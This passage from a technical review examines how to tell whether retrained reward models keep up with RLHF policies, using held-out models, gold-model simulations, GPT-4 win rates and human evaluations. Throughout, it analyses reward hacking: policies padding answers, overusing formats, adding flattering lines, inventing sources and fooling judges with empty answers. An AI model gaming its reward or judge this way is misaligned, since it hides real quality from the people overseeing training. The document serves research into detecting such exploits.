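In every row, half of the apparent gain is error. All of that error shows up in the held-out model's scores when the two models' errors are unrelated, and none of it does when they are identical.

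Two halves of one dataset come from the same labellers, kinds of prompts and answering models, so any habit the labellers had, such as preferring confident answers, is in both. The reward models may also start from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of sharing a pretrained model. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points.

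The reward models differed much more once optimisation began. When one reward model picked the best of several sampled answers, reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored its choices higher than reward models from a different pretraining run did. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on a summarisation task, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers also diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A held-out reward model will therefore tend to share the overestimates of the reward model used in training if both have the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that, for this reason, the Anthropic split may have understated reward hacking.

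Separate pretraining helps, but it cannot remove errors that come from the preference data. In the same experiments, reward models with different pretraining all scored certain patterns too highly, even when combined in ensembles. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Summaries became too long when the reward came from human judgements of quality, and too short when it came from a factual-consistency model. A held-out reward model trained on the same data would probably have scored these outputs too highly as well.

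The 2022 split also does not test whether retraining works, because it used comparisons collected before the iterated rounds. Bai and colleagues proposed those rounds in response to the split's results. They believed that the reward models were failing at high scores for lack of data there, and that comparisons from the latest policy would supply it. Testing this with held-out reward models would mean repeating the split in every round and checking whether the two models' scores begin to separate at a larger KL divergence each time. Both halves would need comparisons from the latest policy, or the held-out model would be as out of date as the one it was meant to check. The halves would also have to stay separate from round to round, whereas developers usually want to pool all their data. Halving the data would lower accuracy by about one percentage point at most, according to a formula that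 Bai and colleagues fitted to their own helpfulness reward models.

### Four rounds against a gold reward model

Simulations can replace the held-out reward model with a gold one that also defines what counts as a good answer. This gives the score trend a defined standard of quality to track, which meaning (b) requires. The gold model also stays the same throughout, so its scores from different rounds share a scale. The best evidence that retrained reward models catch up comes from such a simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

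The policy had 410 million parameters and started from a version fine-tuned on example answers. The reward models had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in others. The gold model had 7 billion, and its developers had trained it to predict human preferences in AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating RLHF. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every 300 steps, the learned and gold reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions not used in training. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

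The KL penalty was so weak that it barely limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model. At a coefficient of 0.0001, a policy that had moved 200 nats lost only 0.02 points.

In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed below zero past a KL divergence of about 200 nats. Later rounds pooled all comparisons and restarted the policy from the fine-tuned version each time. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed, and the policy reached higher gold scores at a given KL divergence. Most of the gain came by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every setting.

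Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the loop:

| Part of the loop | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | All rounds pooled, an equal-sized sample from every round, or the latest round only | Pooling gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward for policy training | The latest reward model, the mean or minimum score of all of them, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70-million-parameter reward models; at 160 million, the mean and the minimum came close to pooling |
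| Starting point of the policy | The fine-tuned version, the last policy, or a blend of the two | Restarting from the fine-tuned version was the most reliable |

Pooling may have succeeded because the reward model had more data or because some of that data was newer. By round four, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the first had 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimisation even without new rounds. A control with 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would separate the two effects, but it was not among the options.

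The other two data options kept the number of comparisons at 1,000 in every round. Both improved greatly over round one and avoided the collapse at high KL, so new comparisons helped even though the amount of data stayed the same. The cleanest version of this test used only the latest comparisons and a restarted policy, but it was the one setting with four seeds instead of eight. The sampled version had all eight and performed slightly better.

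When each round started from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two, as it had in round one, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three or four. Restarting the policy each round, with the same sampled comparisons, improved the gold score every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure without restarts to falling entropy, meaning that after long training the policy's answers had become so uniform that further training could hardly change them. Blending the last policy with its starting point produced steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover. Those seeds matter more than the average for exploitability, which is defined by the worst case.

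Four rounds may also be too few to see what happens to a particular exploit. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used a similar method, with pooled comparisons and a restart each round, but GPT-4.1 ranked the answers and the experiment tracked how often the policy showed a specific bias. The bias rate climbed towards 100% in the first round and rose similarly in the second and third. It rose more slowly in the fourth and stayed much lower only in the fifth, after the bias had become less common in the preference data. Suppressing the bias also reduced the improvement in win rate. An average score could look nearly stable after three rounds while an exploit like this was still fully available.

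### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Wolf and colleagues worried that average scores hide what happens among the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on policy training. Two reward models could give a policy's answers the same average score even if one gives a small share of them very high scores. Training would push the policy towards those answers.

They therefore used a second measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two whole collections of numbers. First they rescaled the learned and gold scores so that each had a mean of zero and a variance of one. Then they measured how similar the two collections were, using a function $k(a,b)$ that equals one when two scores are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. In simplified form:

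$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{learned}, \text{learned})} + \overline{k(\text{gold}, \text{gold})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{learned}, \text{gold})}$$

Each bar means an average over pairs of scores. If the two collections have the same shape, learned scores are on average as close to gold scores as to each other, and the result is about zero. If one has a long tail or a cluster that the other lacks, the result is positive.

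During policy training, the MMD first fell as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the reward model's training data. It then rose at high KL divergence in all four rounds, fastest in the first. In the later rounds, the average learned and gold scores were close at high KL divergence, so the averages alone would have made the reward model look better than it was.

A rise in MMD shows that the two sets of scores have differently shaped distributions, but not necessarily that the policy has found an exploit. MMD would also rise if the reward model ranked every answer correctly and only stretched the scores at the top. A low value is even less reassuring, because MMD compares the two sets of scores without matching them answer by answer. If three answers have gold scores of −1, 0 and 1 and the reward model gives them 1, 0 and −1, MMD is zero even though the ranking is backwards. Rescaling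 with each checkpoint's own scores also removes any bonus that every answer at that checkpoint receives, such as the one for the flattering phrase in the earlier example. The gap in averages can reveal that exploit, so using both measures is better than using either alone.

### How far the simulation carries

The experiment directly tests meaning (b), whether the score tracks the true reward during one policy's training. After a few rounds, the score tracked it much better than before. It is harder to extend that result to production systems or to meaning (c).

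The models were small, partly because the experiments took so long to run. For each seed and setting, a full run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, plus about 18 hours for the gold model's scoring. Size may matter less for the policy than for the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve, and Wolf and colleagues cite this to defend their small policy. But a policy of 410 million parameters may not find the subtler exploits open to a much more capable one.

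A deeper problem is that the gold model makes errors of its own. Researchers usually make it far larger than the trained reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. In this case the ratio was 100 to 1 for the smaller reward models. But the gold model is still a neural network trained to predict preferences. If it overrates long answers, the simulated labels favour long answers, the reward model learns to favour them, and the policy writes them. Both scores rise together and the gap stays closed. This counts as success in the simulation, because the gold model's scores are treated as correct by definition.

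For the same reason, the simulation leaves out labellers who are fooled by the policy's answers. Narrowing the gap to a gold model shows that retraining can transfer the labeller's judgement to the reward model on new kinds of answers, but not that the judgement was right.

Every policy also came from the same optimiser, PPO, at the same penalty strength. Each run gives a lower bound on the maximum exploitability, and running the same method with eight seeds produces eight similar searches. An optimiser designed to look for the reward model's errors might find a wider gap at the same KL divergence.

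A plateau after three rounds does not settle whether the reward model has caught up with the policy. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues borrow a stricter criterion from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's answers produces the same reward model. Known theorems guarantee that repeated retraining converges steadily to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally does not meet this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different best policy. Even a stable reward model would only be the best fit to the answers of the policy that this training method produces.

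In the best-performing setting, restarting each policy from the same fine-tuned model may also have made it easier for the reward model to catch up. Each policy was trained with the same optimiser against a reward model similar to the last one, so it probably produced many of the same kinds of output as earlier policies, which the pooled comparisons already covered. A developer who keeps training the latest policy instead doesn't give the next reward model this advantage, and is closer to the setting in which the average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

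## What does a win rate judged by GPT-4 or another model show?

Reward scores from different rounds are not on the same scale, so developers often compare rounds by their win rates against a named opponent. Human judges are slow and expensive, and many papers on retrained reward models use GPT-4 or another language model instead. Win rates from different rounds are comparable if the prompts, opponent and judge stay the same. The judge is also usually not used in training, so the win rate can reveal that a policy has learned to score well only on its own reward model.

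### How a set of verdicts becomes a percentage

Most of the win rates below come from two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, writes the opponent's answers and judges them against the policy's. Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical queries. The papers discussed here use the same judge, with an older GPT-4 as the opponent.

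Model judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists this as position bias. One remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 256 prompts and counted a tie whenever GPT-4's two verdicts disagreed. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) randomly swapped the order instead, which cancels the bias on average, but each verdict can still depend on which order was drawn.

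Counting ties differently can change a win rate by more than a round of training does. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the second model beat the first on 55.5% of prompts, lost on 11.7% and tied on the rest. Its win rate is therefore 55.5% if only outright wins count, 71.9% if each tie counts as half a win, and 82.6% if ties are excluded.

Judges have also tended to prefer longer answers regardless of content, so AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate alongside the raw one. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the policy if both sides' answers were equally long. The two figures can rank training runs differently. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) compared two versions of the same training round, one that ignored length when choosing training pairs and one that favoured shorter answers among those with similar scores. The version that ignored length had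 a higher raw win rate (36.1% against 32.0%) but a lower length-controlled one (34.7% against 35.8%).

Some of a policy's wordiness comes from its reward model. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested whether reward models prefer a concise good answer to a long bad one. Policies trained with reward models that did better on this test gained more, or lost less, when the win rate was corrected for length.

Win rates also have sampling error. If each prompt is scored as a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.5 points on 805 prompts and about ±6 points on 256 prompts.

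### A fixed opponent or the previous policy

Using the same opponent in every round makes win rates comparable across rounds, but if that opponent is very strong or very weak, the win rate has little room to change. Comparing each policy with the previous round's is more sensitive to small improvements because the two policies have roughly equal ability.

When each policy is compared with the one from the previous round, the opponent changes every round, so the win rates can't be reliably combined to measure total improvement. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons with its predecessor in each of four rounds should beat the starting policy about 83% of the time if the judge's preferences fit a single scale. If they don't, each policy could beat the one before it while the final policy is no better than the starting one.

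The choice of opponent also affects how long an exploit that the judge rewards keeps raising the win rate. The exploit raises it in every round after it appears if the opponent is fixed and lacks the exploit. If the opponent is the previous policy, the exploit raises the win rate only while it is spreading, because the effect cancels once both policies have it. A win rate of 50% after that looks the same as one from a policy that has stopped changing.

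Yuan and colleagues reported win rates both against GPT-4 Turbo and between their own models. Against GPT-4 Turbo, their first two models won 9.9% and 15.4% of comparisons. If a single scale of strength described all three models, the second would beat the first about 62% of the time. In the direct comparison, it won 72%, counting ties as half-wins. The two tests used different prompts, so some mismatch is unsurprising, but it means that a reader cannot convert one kind of win rate into the other.

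### Win rates by round in 2023 and 2024

Meta compared its Llama 2 chat models with ChatGPT over five rounds of RLHF. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2's win rate passed 50% on both helpfulness and harmlessness after the third round. Meta warned that these reward models might favour the policy they had helped to train, so it added GPT-4 as a more neutral judge. Llama 2's lead was smaller under GPT-4, but the latest version's win rate was still above 60%. Using two judges on the same policies is good practice because the difference between their results gives a rough idea of how much the reward model favours its own policy.

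Yuan and colleagues removed the separate reward model. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored them out of five, and trained on pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of this training, and 20.4% after two. It also agreed with human rankings on more pairs of held-out answers, rising from 78.7% to 81.7%, but people had written those answers, so this did not test how well the model judged its own output.

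The average length of the policy's answers more than doubled over the same period, from 1,092 to 2,552. The win rates were not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also say that using one language model as the training reward and another as the final judge may need deeper analysis.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tried to fix a weakness in this method, which trained the model to answer but did not directly train it to judge. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, also compared pairs of its own judgements and trained on the ones it preferred. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.5% after initial fine-tuning to 27.9%, 32.7%, 35.5% and 39.4% over four rounds, while the length of its answers barely changed. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 24.2% to 29.1%.

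In that experiment, only the first two rounds trained the model to judge, and the last two trained only its answers. The win rate rose by 7.2 points over the first two rounds and 6.8 over the last two, so it kept climbing at about the same pace after judge training stopped.

Direct measurements of the model as a judge gave mixed results. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the model's agreement with GPT-4 stayed between 55% and 59% over the four rounds, a variation within sampling error. On pairs of answers the model had picked as its best and worst, agreement rose from 60.1% to 64.5%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last into the later rounds.

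The model also became a more lenient judge and came to prefer judgements with higher scores, and the win rate would not show either change. After two rounds, the average score it gave to one set of answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. When it compared two judgements with different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round, before any of this training, and 98% of the time in the second.

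Win rates can fall as training continues. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran its own method and a model-judge baseline for three rounds, and the length-controlled win rate fell in the third round for both. With one starting model, the baseline went from 20.3% to 21.8% and then to 16.9%. Such a fall is useful evidence of a problem, since the policy was not optimized directly for the benchmark judge's verdicts.

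### Mutual-Taught, step by step

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* reports one of the largest increases in win rate from a method that retrains the reward model. The policy was Llama 3 8B, and the reward model, FsfairX, was about the same size. Each round had four steps:

1. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt and the current reward model scored them. The shortest answer with an above-average score became the better half of a training pair, and the lowest-scoring answer became the worse half.
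2. The policy trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.
3. The reward model compared saved checkpoints with the previous policy on 2,000 prompts, and the checkpoint with the highest win rate became the new policy. Training stopped if no checkpoint reached 60%.
4. The reward model retrained on pairs with one answer from the old policy and one from the new, and the label always named the new policy's answer as better. A filter dropped a pair if the old reward model scored the new answer much lower, by more than one standard deviation of its scores for the old policy's answers.

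The retraining data also included pairs from the first round, with labels from the original reward model. No person or outside model labelled anything during the loop.

The table shows the results beside those of iterative DPO, which ran for three rounds against the original reward model and never retrained it.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Reward model never retrained, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
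| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 23.1% | 38.4% | 54.1% | 47.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 23.1% | 37.3% | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6% | 33.9% | 38.4% | 34.7% |
| Reward model's average on RewardBench | 84.7 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 84.7 |

RewardBench is a public test of reward models on comparisons with known answers.

Retraining can explain only part of the rise from 23.1% to 54.1%, because the first policy trained against the original reward model and had already reached 38.4%. The run without retraining gained 24.1 points, 6.9 fewer than Mutual-Taught. Some of that difference probably has another cause, because Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after one round, when both methods had used the same reward model. The two runs used different learning rates, and an ablation found that Mutual-Taught's checkpoint selection helped the policy.

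Most of the RewardBench gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 86.4 to 95.7. Scores in the other three categories (chat, difficult chat and safety) ended within about a point of where they began. The reward model that scored 87.0 was retrained on the second policy's answers after that policy had finished training, so it had no influence on the 54.1%.

The same version of GPT-4 judged all the win rates, on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and on AlpacaEval 2 it was also the opponent. Ulurmak and Kurban describe self-preference bias, in which a judge favours answers that resemble its own. This bias would lower the policy's win rate at the start, because GPT-4 would be comparing the policy's answers with its own. But if training made the policy's style more like GPT-4's, the effect would shrink and the win rate would rise even if the substance of the answers did not improve.

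Scores on benchmarks with answer keys changed much less than the win rate. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 70.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 65.7% to 64.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores on a common-sense test and a truthfulness test rose, so the average of the four barely changed, from 67.8 to 67.9. The paper suggests that the training prompts emphasised alignment over mathematics and general knowledge, which is plausible because the run without retraining had a similar fall in mathematics. The doubled win rate is evidence that the policy became better at chat, as GPT-4 judges it, which can happen without any improvement in arithmetic.

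### How an exploit could become a positive example

The retraining labels rest on the assumption that the new policy's answers are better than the old policy's. If training has improved the answers overall, most of the labels will be right. But each label applies to the whole answer, including any exploit that spread during the round.

Suppose the reward model overvalues a confident closing line, and policy training raises the share of answers with that line from 10% to 60%. The paper does not report this case, but its method always labels the new policy's answer as better than the old policy's. If we pair one answer from each policy, then in 54% of pairs (0.6 × 0.9) only the new answer has the line, and in 4% (0.4 × 0.1) only the old one does. So 93% of the pairs that differ on the line train the reward model to score the line higher. If the answers differed in no other way, the Bradley-Terry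 fit would give the line a bonus of $\log(54/4) \approx 2.6$ points.

The filter would make this worse because it relies on the old reward model, which already overvalues the closing line. It would rarely drop a new answer that has the line, and would be more likely to drop a pair in which only the old answer has it. Those are the only pairs that train against the line. Choosing checkpoints by their win rate under the old reward model also favours the checkpoint that has best exploited it.

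A human labeller who disliked the closing line would reverse many of those labels. In the Mutual-Taught loop, only the rule that prefers shorter answers can do this, and it addresses just one exploit, which the developers knew about in advance. Even with that rule, the average length of the policy's AlpacaEval 2 answers rose from 1,943 to 2,177 characters in the second round.

A longer experiment in the paper's appendix shows how the old reward model's verdict can go wrong. The researchers divided the policy's training prompts into four smaller sets and ran four rounds:

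| Round | Win rate over the previous policy, judged by the reward model | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the reward model still preferred the new policy on most prompts, but the policy's win rate against GPT-4 fell by 4.6 points. If the loop had continued, the next reward model would have learned from the pairs that these answers were improvements. The 60% threshold stopped the loop and kept the third policy. The researchers had set the threshold with the first round's result in mind, so it worked here, but another run might get worse while its win rate was still above 60%.

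This table is also good evidence for using an outside judge. GPT-4 registered a decline that the reward model's own verdict missed.

### Evidence that the retrained reward model improved

The strongest evidence against the worry about exploits comes from Mistral 7B, a different policy that had not been used in the loop. The researchers trained it for one round against each version of the reward model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% with the version from round one and 46.8% with the version from round two.

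The result with Mistral suggests that the reward model learned something general about good answers. If retraining had mainly taught it to score the Llama policy's habits highly, there would be little reason to expect it to help Mistral. The experiment also optimises a new policy against the retrained reward model, which few papers of this kind try.

The gain of 4.8 points is about as large as the 95% margin of error for a difference between two independent samples of 805 prompts, though using the same prompts for both should narrow that margin. The raw win rate rose more, by 8.2 points, so longer answers may have contributed to that increase. The judge was again GPT-4. If the retrained reward model had moved closer to GPT-4's preferences, including its mistaken ones, Mistral would have moved closer to them too.

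The researchers also tested the reward models' choices directly. Each version picked the best of several answers from the policy as it stood after two rounds, and GPT-4 compared the picks. Reward models from later rounds won more often against the original. This tests the reward model better than the policy's win rate does, because both reward models chose from the same policy's answers. It still measures agreement with GPT-4 on those answers and does not include a search for new exploits.

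In another comparison, the researchers removed the pairs of old and new answers from the retraining data and kept only the pairs labelled by the original reward model. The policy lost 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, but the reward model's RewardBench score did not fall noticeably. The old-and-new pairs therefore helped the policy win, but used alone they slightly lowered the RewardBench score. They may have taught the reward model to favour improvements that RewardBench does not cover, or habits that GPT-4 also favours, and these results fit either explanation.

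### When the win rate becomes the training target

A model judge that plays no part in training is at least partly independent of the reward model. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) removes that separation by training the policy directly on win rate. The judge, Qwen3-14B, compares the policy's answer with an opponent's answer to the same prompt. The policy gets a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so its average reward is its win rate.

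The opponents are three other language models. Each has an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have, and the policy's own rating rises when it wins more often than expected. The probability of meeting opponent $M$ is

$$p(M) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{|R(\pi) - R(M)|}{T}\right)$$

where $R$ here is the Elo rating and $T$ controls how strongly the method favours opponents close to the policy's strength. As the policy improves, it faces stronger opponents. To discourage padding, Zhao and colleagues set the reward to zero whenever the policy's answer was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's.

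On AlpacaEval 2 with the usual GPT-4 judge, the 7-billion-parameter policy's raw win rate rose from 33.4% to 51.2% after 500 training steps, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 33.6% to 38.0%. The length correction removed about three quarters of the gain. The rule against long answers allowed up to 300 extra words, so the policy could still beat an opponent by writing 200 more.

The contrast is starker for a policy trained only against Llama 3.1 70B. Its raw win rate rose to 47.8%, while its length-controlled win rate fell to 31.9%, below the untrained model's. Training against an ordinary reward model also produced a large gap, with 49.0% raw and 37.4% length-controlled, so the problem is not limited to training on win rates.

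The policy's Elo rating was a poor measure of its progress. With the lowest value of $T$, which concentrates training on the closest opponent, the policy reached the highest rating of any setting, about 2,400, but its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate had dropped from 50.8% to 43.6% by step 900. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the main opponent, Qwen3-8B, getting worse. That explanation is hard to accept because the opponents' answers were cached before training and so could not change. A policy that had learned to exploit the training judge would produce the same pattern, but they did not test for this.

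The same risk applies, less directly, when developers use a benchmark to choose between methods. If a team tries twenty versions of a training recipe and keeps the one with the best AlpacaEval 2 result, it has selected for GPT-4's preferences, even though no policy trained on GPT-4's judgments. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that correcting for length generally improved the rankings of proprietary models relative to open ones, which it says is consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's bias towards length.

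### How well model judges agree with people

The case for model judges is that they agree with people about which models are better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that win rates from model judges closely matched those from people for several well-known models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* compared its rankings of 38 models with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Correcting for answer length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

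These correlations are high, but they describe models that differ widely in ability. A judge can put 38 such models in nearly the right order and still misjudge which of two successive versions of one policy is better, because the versions are much closer in ability. The later version has also been trained to raise a learned score, so a habit that both the reward model and the judge score highly would be much more common in it than in unrelated models.

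Agreement on individual answers can be far lower. Zhao and colleagues tested the judge they used in training on pairs of creative-writing answers that experts had rated from 1 to 5. It chose the higher-rated answer 55.1% of the time when the ratings differed by one point, 63.5% when they differed by two, and 64.4% when they differed by three. Accuracy fell to 56.2% when they differed by four, where the choice should be easiest, though there were only 53 such pairs. This judge is much smaller than the leading models, and creative writing is hard to assess, so we should not apply these figures to GPT-4.

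Random errors by the judge pull the win rate towards 50%, which hides some of the improvement. Like random labelling errors, they do not create false progress. False progress requires the judge to err consistently in favour of something the policy has learned to do.

A capable policy may find errors in the benchmark's judge without access to that judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained against model judges can win on Arena-Hard with empty answers that deceive the judge.

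### Exploits that a model judge misses

Length is the best-known bias, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for most of it, but it does not correct for formatting. Ulurmak and Kurban report that a judge's preference for headings, bullet points and other structure can dominate its verdict even when the content stays the same. A policy that learns to format every reply as a list could therefore raise both its raw and its length-controlled win rate.

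Confident errors are harder to deal with, because the judge has to recall or work out the right answer. If a policy invents a plausible date or citation, a judge without access to sources may reward the extra detail and prefer the wrong answer to one that expresses uncertainty. Checking the claims against documents, or using questions with known answers, would catch errors that comparing two answers misses.

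Some exploits are visible only across many answers. The judge compares answers to one prompt at a time, so a habit that looks harmless in a single answer never counts against the policy. Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure, which may be reasonable in any one answer. A policy that sets every story in a lighthouse could also win each comparison. Counting repeated phrases and ideas over a few hundred answers would reveal the problem quickly, without a judge.

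Exploits that score well with both the judge and the reward model for the same reason are the most troublesome. The two models may have trained on similar text, or one may have trained on the other's judgments. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares its results with those of SPPO, another iterative method, whose reward model trained on a large set of preferences from people and GPT-4. SPPO's policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge. That win rate may partly reflect better answers and partly the overlap between GPT-4's judgments and the GPT-4 preferences used to train the reward model.

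A small shared bias can have a large effect on the win rate. Suppose the judge gives answers with a certain habit one undeserved point on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the policy used that habit in every answer and the opponent never did, a win rate of 23.1% would rise to 45%. Mutual-Taught's rise from 23.1% to 54.1% corresponds to about 1.4 points. There is no evidence that a bias of this size explains that result, and the Mistral experiment gives some reason to doubt it. But the win rate would be the same whether the answers improved by 1.4 points or improved by 0.4 and gained one point from bias.

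Adding more model judges helps only if their errors differ. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that models that evaluate other models can come to agree with each other while drifting away from human judgement, so agreement between judges is not enough to validate them. They recommend checking the verdicts against people or against tasks with verifiable results.

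## What do human evaluations of samples show?

Checking a model judge's verdicts against human judgments makes sense because, for most of what a chat model does, the true reward depends on what people would want if they understood the answer properly. Reward scores and GPT-4 verdicts are attempts to predict that. People can also object to an exploit nobody has seen before, while a reward model trained before the exploit appeared won't necessarily give it a lower score.

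Human comparisons can test the reward model's scores as well as the policy's answers. Bai and colleagues describe a rigorous version in which developers save the policy at several points in training, ask crowdworkers to compare the saved versions, and check whether they prefer the later ones as often as the scores predict. If the score rises by two points between two versions and the reward model is calibrated, people should prefer the later version 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 75% of the time, the real gain is about 1.1 points, and the reward model has overstated it by 0.9. Of the four metrics, this one comes closest to showing whether the score tracks the true reward when there is no gold reward model.

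Human evaluations are expensive, so developers usually run them on a few checkpoints and a limited set of prompts, with raters who spend a few minutes or less on each answer. For Llama 2, Meta used reward scores to choose among the candidate models in each round and asked people to evaluate only the major versions.

Reading samples, even informally, can reveal problems that a score misses. *Llama 2* reports that the third RLHF version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming lines, although the models were improving overall. Meta's developers found this by looking at samples. They had been training each version only on answers from the version before it, and adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

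### Weekly retraining at Anthropic, 2022

In the Anthropic project, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the assistant. At each turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. In the last phase, Bai and colleagues deployed new policies roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. They often had several policies running at once, so the conversations provided both training data and a measure of which policies people preferred.

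They converted these preferences into Elo scores, using the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two policies' scores. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in a different unit. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, and a lead of 100 Elo points means that people prefer the stronger policy 64% of the time. Because the units convert, Bai and colleagues could set the human results beside the reward model's predictions, which is how they learned that the predictions were too optimistic for the later policies.

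Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to policies trained only on earlier data. But the later policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and another on a mixed dataset of the same size. A third of the mixed dataset came from the start of the project, a third compared answers that an early reward model had picked out of several samples, and a third came from the weekly rounds. They trained a policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed dataset.

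This is good evidence that newer comparisons produce a better policy, even when the amount of data stays the same. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, which supplied only a third of the mixture. Part of the benefit could also come from better labels, since Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed and probably got better as the project went on. The crowdworkers compared policies and did not search for exploits in the reward model.

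The crowdworkers' own judgement is harder to assess. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues selected workers mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. The researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

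Crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, despite instructions that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward honest answers. If raters don't check links, which takes a few seconds each, a policy that invents sources will gain in human evaluation as well as in reward score.

The reward models trained on these choices had a related weakness. In one test written by Anthropic researchers, the models strongly preferred a fluent explanation of US presidential elections with incorrect details over an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues think the unfamiliar, human-written text may have contributed, so the crowdworkers' habits are only one possible cause.

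### Llama 2's human evaluation, 2023

Meta's evaluation was much larger than most, with more than 4,000 single-turn and multi-turn prompts. Three annotators compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Counting ties as half-wins gives it a win rate of 51.8%. Its win rate was above 60% when GPT-4 was the judge, but the prompts were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the judges alone.

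With about 4,000 prompts, the sampling error on Llama 2's 36% win rate is only around ±1.5 points. The instructions given to ChatGPT affected the result far more. Meta had given ChatGPT the same introductory instructions as Llama 2, asking it to be helpful, respectful and honest. When Meta repeated the evaluation without those instructions for ChatGPT, Llama 2's win rate rose to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single questions.

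The prompts covered factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and dialogue. They included no coding or reasoning, and in multi-turn conversations the annotators judged only the final reply. *Llama 2* lists these gaps as limitations. It also reports that when both models answered a factual question correctly, annotators sometimes preferred Llama 2's answer for its style. The model's lead on factual questions is therefore a poor measure of how often it makes things up.

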